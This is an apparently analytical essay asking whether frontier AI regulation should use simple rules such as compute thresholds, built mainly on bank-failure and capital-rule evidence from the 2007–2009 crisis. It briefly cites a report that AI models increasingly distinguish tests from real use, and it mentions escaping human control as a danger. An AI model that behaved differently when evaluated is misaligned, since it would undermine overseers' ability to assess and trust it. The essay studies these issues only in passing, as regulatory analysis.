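# Whether Frontier AI Meets the Conditions under Which Simple Regulatory Rules Outperform Detailed Ones

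## The case for simple rules under uncertainty, and what it requires of AI

Regulators of dangerous activities have to sort cases, for example by deciding which banks are close to failing or which AI models need safeguards before release. A simple rule sorts them by one or a few easily measured quantities and ignores other available information. A detailed rule uses many measurements, models or tests, and tries to match each obligation closely to the risk. Most people would expect the detailed rule to be more accurate because it uses more information, provided the regulator has the resources to apply it.

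After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, economists at the Bank of England disputed this. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech to central bankers, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that detailed bank regulation might be both more expensive and worse at preventing crises. One reason to use less information is that gathering it costs money, but they also made the stronger claim that ignoring information can produce better decisions even when it is free. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a joint study by the Bank and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) tested the stronger claim on bank failures and simulated loan losses, and found that simple measures often did better.

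Governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Bank's argument applies here only if frontier AI meets the conditions that make simple rules accurate. There is a serious case that it does not, because breaking into computer networks, helping someone build a biological weapon and escaping human control are very different dangers, and one crude measure may track none of them well.

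### Risk and uncertainty

The argument starts from a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved the word "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with the share of bottles that burst in a champagne factory. Under "uncertainty" nobody knows the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to a group of similar cases. Knight treated the difference as partly one of degree, since even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped by a common feature. This matters for AI because an analyst can always pool cases, for example by counting AI incidents of every kind together, but then has to ask whether they are similar enough to learn from.

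Economists disagree about how much of life is uncertain in this sense. Some hold that a rational person can attach a probability to anything, which would reduce all uncertainty to risk. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, a note from a European network of central bankers and academics, rejects that view, using the coronavirus pandemic as an example. People had imagined such a pandemic beforehand, but it was not a draw from a known distribution, as twenty heads in a row from a fair coin would be. The case for simple rules does not depend on settling this dispute, because even a regulator who attaches a probability to everything has to estimate those probabilities, and the estimates can be poor.

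Haldane and Madouros argue that policy should respond to every small change in conditions under risk, but that under uncertainty it may do better to respond only to large ones.

### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

Suppose a statistician fits a curve to a sample of data and uses it to predict new cases. Now imagine many statisticians doing the same, each with a different sample of the same size. Their curves will differ. Bias is the gap between the average of all those curves and the true one. Variance is the scatter of the individual curves around their own average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no curve could predict. Aikman and colleagues state the relation between them as

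prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

A flexible model has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern. But it has many parameters to estimate, so in a small sample it also fits random noise, which statisticians call overfitting. A rigid model misses part of the pattern, but it makes much the same error in every sample. The flexible model predicts better only if it reduces the error from bias by more than it increases the error from variance.

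Aikman and colleagues illustrate this with temperatures over a year. They fit polynomials to 30 noisy observations. A polynomial's degree limits how many bends its curve can have, and degree 1 is a straight line. Polynomials of degree 1 and 2 have too few bends to follow the seasons. Degree 3 predicts best, and the error grows from degree 4 upwards. Degree 2 gives a smaller error than degree 10, although a polynomial of degree 10 can match the true shape and one of degree 2 cannot.

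They describe the observations as London temperatures from the year 2000, which is not quite right. The figure comes from *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) and shows a fictional location whose true temperature curve is a degree-3 polynomial. Gigerenzer and Brighton had to invent the curve because calculating bias requires knowing the true one. With samples of 30 observations from the real London data, degree 4 predicted best, and the error again rose at lower and higher degrees. The lesson therefore still holds, but with real data a regulator can measure only the total error on new cases, and only if new cases arrive.

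In both versions, a curve of middling complexity performed best, and the best degree depends on the sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that the ranking of two methods can reverse as observations accumulate, with the simple one more accurate at first and the complicated one later. The reversal can require a lot of data. Aikman and colleagues cite a study of investors who either split their money equally among 25 assets or used past returns to calculate the ideal mix. The equal split estimates nothing, so it has no variance. The calculated mix needed more than 3,000 months of data, about 250 years, to beat it.

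The formula supports less than its users sometimes suggest. It assumes that the true pattern is fixed and that both the sample and future cases are drawn from it. Those conditions are closer to Knight's risk than to his uncertainty. The formula proves that simplicity can help when data are scarce, but the rest of the case for simple rules needs separate support.

### Three conditions

Aikman and colleagues give several reasons why financial crises involve uncertainty. Crises are rare, so there are few precedents, and economists do not understand their causes well. Small shocks can tip a financial system from one state into another, and people change their behaviour as their beliefs change, so relationships estimated in one period may not hold in the next. These reasons give three conditions for preferring a simple rule: scarce data, poorly understood causes and regime shifts.

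Scarce data increase variance, especially for the rule with the most to estimate. For a rule about disasters, the number of disasters usually matters more than the number of cases, since a thousand banks that never came under strain reveal little about what makes a bank fail under strain. The condition holds if there are few harmful cases on record compared with the quantities the detailed rule has to estimate. A more direct check is to fit the detailed rule twice, on two halves of the record, and see how often the two versions disagree. AI may meet this condition because data on harm are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. But data on ability are plentiful, because developers can give a model as many test tasks as they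 like. How well these data can substitute for data on harm varies by danger.

Poorly understood causes affect bias. A detailed rule can offset its higher variance with low bias only if the model inside it has roughly the right form. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a paper in medical statistics, distinguishes this problem from a shortage of data. As the number of patients grows, a model's predictions approach the best attainable if its form is correct, but may never reach that level if its form is wrong. Waiting for more data therefore won't make up for ignorance about causes. Such ignorance removes the detailed rule's advantage without improving the simple rule. It may also make the simple rule worse, because whoever picks the one quantity to measure needs some idea of how the harm comes about. The condition holds if specialists with the same data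 but different theories rank the cases differently, or if they repeatedly fail to predict the intermediate steps on the way to harm.

A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that produces outcomes, and the formula does not account for it. After a shift, a rule fitted to old data has a new bias because it describes the old process. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that detailed rules suffer more from this because they model fine features of the old population, which are less likely to last than coarse ones. Hand's example uses two-year personal loans from a major British bank in the 1990s. Hand used 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers to build a simple rule, in essence a weighted sum of customer characteristics, and a more complicated decision tree, and then applied both to later customers in order. The tree had the lower error at first,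 but its lead started to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years to be sure which loans were good, and by then it was considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree would have been ready for use just as its lead started to fade.

One can detect a regime shift by holding a rule fixed and checking whether its accuracy falls on newer cases. The delay in discovering harms matters as much as the shift. If a new generation of AI models arrives before the harms of the last one are known, a rule fitted to those harms is out of date when it first applies.

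Hand's evidence gives only limited support for simple rules. The simple rule eventually performed as well as the tree but did not beat it. In *Rejoinder*, his reply to critics, Hand accepted that statisticians have good methods for following a drifting population, though people seldom build them into classification rules. The original paper also quotes a warning from another researcher, Hoadley, that the relationship between any variable and the outcome may change, so no variable should dominate a rule. A rule based on one measure goes against that advice. Regime shifts favour coarse rules over finely fitted ones, but they may also favour several coarse measures over one.

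### Two requirements that usually go unstated

Even where all three conditions hold, a simple rule can still lose. The information it ignores must matter less than the error that regulators would make in estimating its effect. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the exact condition for linear regression, the standard method of predicting an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. Leaving out q variables that truly affect the outcome improves predictions when

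qσ² > S

where σ² is the variance of the noise and S is the sum, over all cases in the sample, of the squared effect of the omitted variables that the remaining ones cannot reproduce. The left side is the variance saved and the right side is the bias added. Omission therefore pays when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are weak, or the variables that stay in carry much the same information as those that go.

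In a linear regression, whether leaving out a variable improves predictions depends on how large its effect is relative to the noise. If its separate effect is typically a tenth as large as the noise, predictions are better without it up to about 100 cases and worse beyond that. If its effect is as large as the noise, leaving it out makes predictions worse almost from the first case. Few real dangers fit a linear regression, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show that omitting a variable can be a mistake even when data are scarce.

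One objection to simple rules is that AI's dangers are too varied for one measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged", strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easier ones, and concludes that a single metric can hardly capture them. If a model can be expert at hacking and mediocre at biology, a single score omits a large effect, the kind of ability the model has. The score would then be biased about at least one of the two dangers, and a shortage of data would not correct that. Defenders of a single measure could use the same inequality to reply that if abilities rise and fall together across models, one score already carries most of the information about each. Deciding between these views requires measuring how closely the abilities move together.

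The other unstated requirement is that the simple measure must stay linked to danger after companies respond to the rule. Companies change their behaviour when they are regulated, whereas temperatures are unaffected by the curve fitted to them. Aikman and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out banks' responses, which is an important omission. The first international capital rules, the Basel I accord of 1988, put loans into a few broad classes, and critics feared that banks would keep the riskiest loans in each class, since these required no more capital than the safe ones and paid better. Haldane and Madouros note that banks did eventually exploit the breadth of those classes.

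Detailed rules can also be gamed, perhaps more easily than simple ones. In *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and systemic risk*, Trapanese (2022) of the Bank of Italy judges that simple rules are harder to game but more likely to mismeasure risk, and that banks and markets adapt to both kinds. In AI, how easily a rule can be gamed depends heavily on what it measures. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) note that a developer who cuts training compute without changing its methods gets a less capable model, but that the developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark with little loss of real ability. A cluster of models just under a threshold, or models under it that prove as dangerous as those above, would suggest that the measure no longer tracks risk.

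### What an AI rule can measure

Developers first pretrain a frontier model on enormous amounts of text and other data, and the model adjusts its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and pretraining loss is how badly the model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People may judge the outputs, or an automatic check may, for instance by testing whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers then often add software that lets the model use tools and act as an agent.

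A capability evaluation tests what the finished model can do, especially dangerous things such as finding exploitable flaws in software. It measures danger more directly than compute does, but it is still an estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. It also says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

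The EU's AI Act contains both simple and detailed rules. One simple rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The same article offers more detailed routes to this classification, through benchmarks and other technical assessments of capability or through a Commission decision that weighs a list of criteria. For models in this class, a Code of Practice adds much more detailed obligations. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers just one commitment in the Code. That commitment contains three measures, and the first alone divides responsibility for risk into four kinds. Much of this detail concerns how a company organises itself, and detail affects accuracy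 only if it helps to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their providers.

*From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, contrasts broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to evaluate models under a set protocol. Such principles are vague rather than simple, because they specify nothing to measure and leave someone to judge whether a system complies. The paper assumes that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change fast, much as the Bank's researchers assume about finance, but it reaches a different conclusion, that regulators should begin with principles under close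 oversight and move towards specific rules as they learn. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to avoid fine-tuned rules, but it supports blunt numerical rules only with further premises.

### Strictness, triggers and limits

Simplicity is also separate from strictness. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP and one of 10^28 FLOP are equally simple, but the lower one catches far more models. Basel I was simple, and Aikman and colleagues state that it left the banking system dangerously short of capital. In one of their tests, they made the comparison fair by rescaling the simple rule to require the same capital on average as the detailed one. The equivalent for AI is to compare rules that catch the same number of models and see which catches the more dangerous ones. Otherwise, a strict simple rule may look accurate only because it catches nearly every model.

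Some rules set a limit, while others, like the EU's compute threshold, trigger scrutiny. A company whose model meets the threshold must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The model is then presumed to pose systemic risk unless that presumption is rebutted. Another recital, also reproduced by the firm, calls for officials to adjust the threshold as technology changes and to supplement it with benchmarks. Heim and Koessler defend using compute as an initial filter. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, none of them perfectly, so they would use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look and capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute and capability tests the same roles.

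A rule used as a trigger needs a different kind of accuracy from a rule used as a limit. If a trigger flags a harmless model, the closer look can correct the mistake, but if it misses a dangerous one, the mistake may never be corrected. A crude measure can therefore work well as a trigger if it seldom misses dangerous models, even if it raises many false alarms. With a limit, there is no second look to correct errors in either direction. Minimum capital for banks is a limit, since the ratio alone determines how much capital a bank must have. The Bank's researchers were defending simple rules as limits, which is the more demanding use, so a compute threshold that works well as a first filter would not show that a simple rule can work as a limit for AI.

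## Predicting which banks would fail in the 2007-2009 crisis

The best-known evidence for the Bank of England's argument compares two measures of a bank's capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before the bank's creditors lose anything. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, with every asset counted equally. The risk-weighted capital ratio divides the same capital by a total in which each asset is multiplied by a weight for its estimated riskiness. Under Basel I, a corporate loan had a weight of 100% and a mortgage 50%, so a bank with $4 billion of capital whose only assets were $100 billion of mortgages would have had a leverage ratio of 4% and a risk-weighted ratio of 8%.

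The risk-weighted ratio uses the same information as the leverage ratio, plus information about how risky the assets are. If the weights are roughly right, it should better predict which banks are in danger of failing.

### The largest banks

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 of them as failed because they either went into resolution (the official procedure for dealing with a failing bank) or needed government intervention.

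Before the crisis, banks that later failed had leverage ratios averaging 1.2 percentage points lower than those of the survivors. The difference was significant at the 1% level, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if the two groups did not really differ. Their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. Haldane and Madouros then used both ratios together to predict failure in a logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. The leverage ratio remained significant at the 1% level, but adding the risk-weighted ratio did not detectably improve the prediction.

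For 45 of the banks, capital could also be measured in three ways: by a broad regulatory definition, by a narrower one, and by the bank's stock market value. Under each definition, the ratio of capital to total assets explained the failures about three to eight times as well as the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets.

These results are weaker evidence against complex, model-based risk weights than Haldane and Madouros suggest. As Aikman and colleagues point out, banks still reported their end-2006 ratios under Basel I, which had only a few categories of risk. Banks could already use their own models for trading risk, but a committee had fixed the weights on loans. The committee had not fitted those weights to a small sample, so overfitting is unlikely to explain their poor performance. More likely, the weights were wrong for this crisis, for instance in treating every mortgage as half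 as risky as a corporate loan, an error that counts as bias in the bias-variance formula. The test therefore shows that mistaken information about risk can be worse than none, but it provides little evidence about the models with thousands of estimated parameters that came in with Basel II.

A regulator also has to decide where to set the minimum. Haldane and Madouros calculate that a leverage ratio of about 4% would have produced the fewest missed failures and false alarms, and that protecting the largest banks from failure would have required more than 7%. The new international minimum was 3%. In the slightly larger sample that Aikman and colleagues used, the median leverage ratio was 3.46% for banks that failed and 4.69% for those that survived. By that measure, more than half of the failed banks would have met a 3% minimum, and more than half of the survivors would have fallen short of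 a 7% minimum.

### Small American banks

The ranking reversed when Haldane and Madouros made the same comparison among about 8,500 American banks insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Most were small and regional, and 442 had entered receivership since 2007. In this group, a low risk-weighted ratio predicted failure at the 1% significance level, but a low leverage ratio was not a significant predictor even at the 10% level.

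With both ratios in the same regression, the leverage ratio changed sign. Among banks with equal risk-weighted ratios, those with more capital per dollar of assets were more likely to fail. This looks perverse, but simple arithmetic explains it:

leverage ratio ÷ risk-weighted ratio = risk-weighted assets ÷ total assets

The right-hand side is the average risk weight of a bank's assets. If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold assets with higher weights on average. Those banks failed more often, so for small banks the weights were in fact higher on riskier assets and, if anything, understated the difference in risk.

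Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. American banks were already subject to a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets because the rule required no more capital for these than for safer ones. The risk-weighted ratio would then have reflected a risk that the leverage ratio did not. Alternatively, small banks' business may be easier to assess, so that risk weights work better for them than for a global bank.

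There is some evidence for each explanation. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio also performed relatively poorly for the American banks in their sample of very large banks. Those banks were hardly simple, but they too were subject to the American leverage rule, which favours the first explanation. *Predicting bank failures* (Yang, 2016) favours the second. It studied 417 American failures between 2008 and 2012, and although all the banks were subject to the leverage rule, which ratio predicted failure better still depended on size. Among the largest tenth, adding the leverage ratio to a model that already contained the risk-weighted ratio improved it significantly, while adding the risk-weighted ratio to a model that contained the leverage ratio did not. The reverse was true among the other 90%.

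Internal models can hardly explain the leverage ratio's advantage among large banks here, although Yang suggests that such banks may have used them to hide risk. The 417 failed banks had only $236 billion of assets between them, and American rules generally reserved internal models for organisations with more than $250 billion each. Hardly any of the 100 largest banks failed, because the government rescued those in trouble and Yang did not count rescues as failures. The "large" banks in this test were therefore mostly medium-sized. The leverage ratio's advantage among them was modest, and it was significant only at the 10% level when Yang used each bank's average ratios from the year up to September 2008.

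Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to adopt a simple rule. If the first is right, the leverage ratio predicted well among global banks partly because most of their regulators were not using it, and it would predict less well once they adopted it. Because of this danger, Haldane and Madouros recommend putting the two ratios on a more equal footing instead of relying on leverage alone.

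### How many failures a detailed model needs

Haldane and Madouros also used the small banks to test directly whether scarce data favour simple models. American supervisors commonly assess a bank on capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Haldane and Madouros represented each of these by one number:

- **Capital:** the risk-weighted ratio.
- **Asset quality:** the share of loans on which payments were overdue.
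- **Management:** costs relative to income.
- **Earnings:** profit relative to assets.
- **Liquidity:** the share of assets held in cash, American government bonds and deposits with other banks.

They drew a random sample of banks, fitted several models to it and used them to predict failures among about 4,300 other banks. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. One model used all five indicators, others used a single indicator, and the simplest used the sample's failure rate as every bank's probability of failure.

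With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model predicted worse than all the single-indicator models and even the constant. With 1,000 banks, it beat the constant but still predicted worse than the model that used only liquidity.

About 5% of the banks failed, so a sample of 100 contained about five failures. From these, the full model had to estimate six numbers, one for each indicator and a constant. Even with a sample of 1,000, which contained about 50 failures, the four extra indicators made the predictions worse on balance. This is the speech's clearest evidence that a shortage of failures can make a detailed model worse, because variance explains this result but not the comparison of capital ratios.

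Haldane and Madouros scored the models by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. When failures are rare, predicting the same low probability for every bank scores well because it is nearly right about almost all of them, but it doesn't help a regulator tell banks apart. The liquidity indicator also won partly because of hindsight, since a regulator with a small sample would have had to guess which of the five indicators to use. Finally, the banks used for fitting and those used for testing went through the same crisis, so the experiment doesn't test how the models perform after a regime shift.

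### Eleven measures compared

Aikman and colleagues extended the test on large banks to 116 banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed and 74 survived. They compared eleven measures taken at the end of 2006. For each one, they found the threshold that best separated failed banks from survivors, giving equal weight to the hit rate (the share of failed banks flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of survivors flagged). The gap between the two rates would be 100 percentage points for a measure that separated the groups perfectly and zero for a useless one. Eight of the eleven measures appear below, with gaps calculated from rounded figures.

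| Measure at end-2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, survivors | Flag a bank if | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | below 4.15% | about 40 points |
| Stock-market value ÷ total assets | 8.07% | 11.93% | below 10.14% | about 40 |
| Wholesale funding (borrowing from financial institutions and markets) | $264bn | $122bn | above $177bn | about 40 |
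| Loans ÷ retail deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | above 1.42 | about 34 |
| Stock-market value ÷ risk-weighted assets | 16.82% | 21.12% | below 16.82% | about 30 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | below 8.72% | about 22 |
| Net stable funding ratio (weights funding by stability and assets by liquidity) | 0.91 | 0.92 | below 1.02 | about 14 |
| Cash and government bonds ÷ total assets | 0.04 | 0.06 | below 0.04 | about 14 |

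The best threshold for the risk-weighted ratio is above the median surviving bank's ratio, so it flagged more than half of the banks that survived. Among funding measures, the more complex one also did worse. The net stable funding ratio, which regulators later adopted, was less accurate than the simple loan-to-deposit ratio, which leaves out most of the information the other includes.

Not all simple measures predicted failure well. The share of assets in cash and government bonds is as simple as the leverage ratio, but it tied for last. Almost the same measure had been the best single predictor among small American banks, so a regulator who relied on that result would have chosen one of the worst measures for large banks. Wholesale funding tied for best, but it is measured in dollars and so partly reflects a bank's size. Aikman and colleagues say it needs careful interpretation for that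 reason.

### A decision tree against a regression

Since banks fail for different reasons, Aikman and colleagues also tested a simple way of combining measures. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, in which at least one answer to each question settles the matter. Doctors have used one to decide which patients with suspected heart attacks need intensive care. The tree for banks has four questions:

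1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, give the bank a red flag and stop.
2. Is its stock-market value below 16.8% of risk-weighted assets? If so, red flag.
3. Is its wholesale funding below $177 billion? If so, green flag.
4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, red flag, and if not, green.

A bank that gets a red flag at either of the first two questions cannot make up for it with good answers to the others. The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so it gets a red flag at the first question even though its stock-market value and its ratio of loans to deposits looked healthy. A regression would have weighed these strengths against the low leverage ratio and might have given a weaker warning. UBS later needed large-scale support from the Swiss authorities.

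The tree gives a green flag to the American bank Wachovia, which failed. Wachovia passes the first two questions, with a leverage ratio of 5.6% and a stock-market value of 20.4% of risk-weighted assets. Its wholesale funding was too high for a green flag at the third question, but it gets one at the fourth because its loans were only 1.21 times its deposits. Wachovia failed partly because it held a great deal of subprime debt (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and none of the four questions covers the kind of loans a bank has made.

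Across all the banks, the tree flagged 82% of those that failed and 50% of those that survived. The leverage ratio alone flagged 74% of the failures and 35% of the survivors. With 42 failures and 74 survivors, the tree would catch about three more failing banks than the leverage ratio, but would also raise about eleven more false alarms. The tree is therefore better only if missing a failing bank is more than about three times as bad as raising a false alarm. That could well be true for a rule used as a trigger, but it is harder to defend for one used as a limit.

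To compare the tree with a regression, Aikman and colleagues had an algorithm build trees from a random 70% of the banks, fitted a logistic regression to the same banks using the same measures, and tested both on the remaining 30%, repeating the process 1,000 times. The regression beat the algorithm's trees when both used all four measures, but the trees tended to do better when wholesale funding was left out. The tree the researchers built from their own economic judgement did slightly better than the algorithm's trees, but they built it after the crisis, when it was already well known that weak funding had brought down many banks. They conclude that the two methods perform comparably and that more tests are needed to rank them, and they reached the same conclusion in the version published in a journal in 2021.

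A tie is too weak to support the argument for simple rules, but the regression was not very detailed. It used at most four variables and was fitted to about 30 failures, assuming every bank had complete data. The five-indicator model, which did worse than a constant, was fitted to only about five failures. Together, the two results suggest that modest detail does not make predictions worse once there are a few dozen failures to fit.

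### Other periods and other methods

Earlier and later studies, several of which Yang reviews, disagree on which capital ratio is better. Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000) looked at American banks that failed between 1989 and 1993. They found that the leverage and risk-weighted ratios predicted failure equally well less than two years ahead, but that the risk-weighted ratio was better over longer periods. Mayes and Stremmel (2014), covering 1992 to 2012, found the leverage ratio slightly better. Two international studies of the 2007-2009 crisis also favoured the leverage ratio, although neither predicted failures. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues looked at banks' share prices, and Blundell-Wignall and Roulet looked at an estimate of how close each bank was to default.

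Some of the disagreement may come from how far ahead each study tried to predict. Yang's data show that the risk-weighted ratios of banks that failed were below those of survivors years in advance, while their leverage ratios began to fall behind only 10 to 12 quarters before failure, so the detailed measure gave earlier warning, at least for small banks. This fits Haldane and Madouros's result for small banks, which used ratios from the end of 2006 to predict failures up to about five years later. But the difference in time horizon cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Yang found the risk-weighted ratio better for small banks even one year ahead.

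In *What do bankruptcy prediction models tell us about banking regulation?*, Durand and Le Quang (2021) reach a conclusion more favourable to simple rules. They studied 4,707 American banks between 2000 and 2018, of which 454 failed, and found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure a year ahead no better than capital divided by total assets. As most American banks are small, this conflicts with the findings of Yang and of Haldane and Madouros. Durand and Le Quang also found that, other things being equal, banks with more liquid assets were more likely to fail, and they suggest that this is because such assets earn too little. Haldane and Madouros found the opposite relationship in their data, so liquidity would be a poor basis for a rule.

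They also compared logistic regression with two much more flexible methods. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a neural network passes the data through layers of adjustable connections. On American banks outside the training data, the regression identified 85% of failures, the random forest 86% and the neural network 91%, though it also raised the most false alarms. With hundreds of failures in the training data, the flexible methods' added complexity did not make their predictions worse, but it improved them only a little.

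All three methods did badly on Durand and Le Quang's European data, which covered 3,529 banks and 205 failures. The random forest caught 97% of the failures in the data used to fit it but only 52% of those among new banks, while the regression fell from 71% to 53%. The random forest overfit badly but still beat the simpler regression overall, because it caught about as many failures among new banks and raised fewer false alarms.

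The Bank of England has since moved some way from the idea of a single measure. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) returned to large global banks and their ratios from 2005 and 2006 in *The more the merrier?*, a Bank working paper co-written by Sujit Kapadia, who had also worked on the 2014 study. They applied simple thresholds to measures of capital and liquidity, first one at a time and then in combination, to see which would have identified the banks that failed. They say the results generally support using a small portfolio of different measures. A few thresholds are still far simpler than a model with thousands of parameters, so the disagreement is about how simple a rule should be. It bears on whether a single number could cover several different dangers from AI.

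### What made these tests possible

These comparisons depended on having enough failures. The leverage ratio caught 74% of the 42 failed banks in the sample that Aikman and colleagues used. Treating the banks as independent gives that figure a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. With five failures, the margin would be about 38 points, too wide to tell whether the leverage ratio was excellent or useless. The true margins are wider because banks in a crisis are not independent. All 42 failures came from the same crisis, and Aikman and colleagues warn that the next one may differ.

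Researchers also had to decide what counts as a failure. For small American banks this was easy, because the FDIC publishes a list. Europe has no such list, so Durand and Le Quang relied on a commercial database that recorded which banks had closed. They give this as one likely reason for their poor results there. For the largest banks, failure was partly a matter of judgement, since governments rescued most of those that would have collapsed. Aikman and colleagues mostly followed an existing classification, which counted a bank as failed if it defaulted, was fully nationalised, or met three of six conditions, such as receiving heavy emergency lending or being partly nationalised. They classified five banks differently, including UniCredit and Nordea.

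Finally, every bank had published its capital and total assets before the crisis, under accounting rules similar enough to make the figures comparable. American banks could leave more of their derivatives out of total assets, but Aikman and colleagues corrected for this where they had the data, and their main results hardly changed.

A similar test of a rule for frontier AI would need a few dozen models that had caused serious harm, a larger number that had not, and a measure that developers had recorded in the same way for all of them before any harm occurred. Training compute might serve as that measure, as total assets did for banks, but a list of models that had caused serious harm would be harder to compile.

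## Simulated capital rules for banks, and where the simple rule lost

Aikman and colleagues could not use the failures of 2007–2009 to test whether banks' own risk models make good capital rules, because the banks in the data still reported their capital under Basel I. They instead simulated long histories of losses on corporate loans, applied capital rules of increasing complexity to each history, and counted the shortfalls, meaning the years in which losses exceeded the capital a rule required.

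### The rules and the simulated histories

Basel I requires £8 of capital for every £100 lent to a company, however risky the company is. The standardised approach in Basel II, the 2004 revision of the rules, sets the requirement according to the borrower's credit rating. For each £100, it requires £1.60 if the rating is AA- or better, £4 for the A ratings, £8 for BBB and BB, and £12 for anything lower.

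Basel II also allows a model-based rule, the internal ratings-based approach. A bank uses its own model to sort borrowers into grades, estimates the probability that a borrower in each grade will default within a year, and enters that estimate in a formula that sets its required capital. The Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors that writes these rules, designed the formula so that losses would exceed capital in only one year in 1,000.

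The simulation applies every rule to the same loans with the same ratings. The simulated bank estimates only each grade's default probability, using the average default rate over the previous five years. Basel I therefore uses one fixed number for all loans, the standardised approach uses a fixed number for each band of ratings, and the model-based rule uses a number for each grade that changes every year.

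The default rates come from the rating agency Moody's, which recorded the share of corporate bond issuers at each rating that defaulted each year from 1920 to 2011. Aikman and colleagues cut these 92 years into overlapping ten-year blocks, drew blocks at random and joined them into 100 histories of 100,000 years each. Drawing whole blocks keeps bad years clustered, as they were in reality. The mix of loans is modelled on that of four large British banks in 2012.

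These ten million simulated years recombine the same 92 real ones, so no simulated year can have a higher default rate than the highest Moody's recorded. Early and late blocks come from the same pool, so the simulation also cannot contain a lasting change in conditions. It therefore tests how the rules cope with scarce data and clustered defaults, but not with a regime shift.

### Why calm years weaken the model-based rule

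Corporate defaults are rare for long periods and then come in bursts. After a burst, the five-year average default rate is high and the model-based rule requires a lot of capital. Five years later, the bad years drop out of the average, so the estimated probability of default and the capital requirement both fall, even though the loans may be no safer. If the next burst comes after a long calm, the bank has too little capital to absorb the losses.

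The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which houses the Basel Committee's secretariat, publishes example risk weights from the formula that show roughly how much required capital can change. Suppose a bank has lent £100 to companies in one grade and loses 45% of any loan that defaults. If the last five years include a crisis and the average default rate is 10%, the bank needs about £20 of capital, counting both the expected loss and the formula's allowance for larger losses. Once the crisis years drop out of the average and it falls to 0.5%, the bank needs less than £6. If 15% of the borrowers then default, the bank loses £6.75, more than the capital the formula required. Basel I would have required £8 throughout.

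Aikman and colleagues show the same thing in one simulated century of loans rated B, a low grade but not the lowest. The model-based rule had five shortfalls, Basel I had two and the standardised approach had none. When the bank averaged over 20 years instead of five, the model-based rule had one shortfall.

This is the variance problem the Bank's argument predicts. Five annual figures are a tiny sample, and because bad years cluster, five consecutive years are less informative than five picked at random.

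### The results, and whether strictness explains them

The table gives the share of years with a shortfall and the average spare capital (capital left over after losses) as a percentage of the loans.

| Loans | Shortfalls: model-based | Shortfalls: standardised | Shortfalls: Basel I | Spare capital: model-based | Spare capital: standardised | Spare capital: Basel I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
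| AA | 2.4% | 0 | 0 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| A | 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 1.4% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| BBB | 1.7% | 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| BB | 3.1% | 0 | 0 | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| B | 1.9% | 0 | 1.2% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 6% |
| CCC-C | 6.4% | 18.7% | 30% | 16.6% | 8.8% | 6% |
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0 | 0 | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Over the whole portfolio, capital under the model-based rule fell short in about 1% of years, ten times the intended rate of 0.1%. It never fell short under the two simpler rules.

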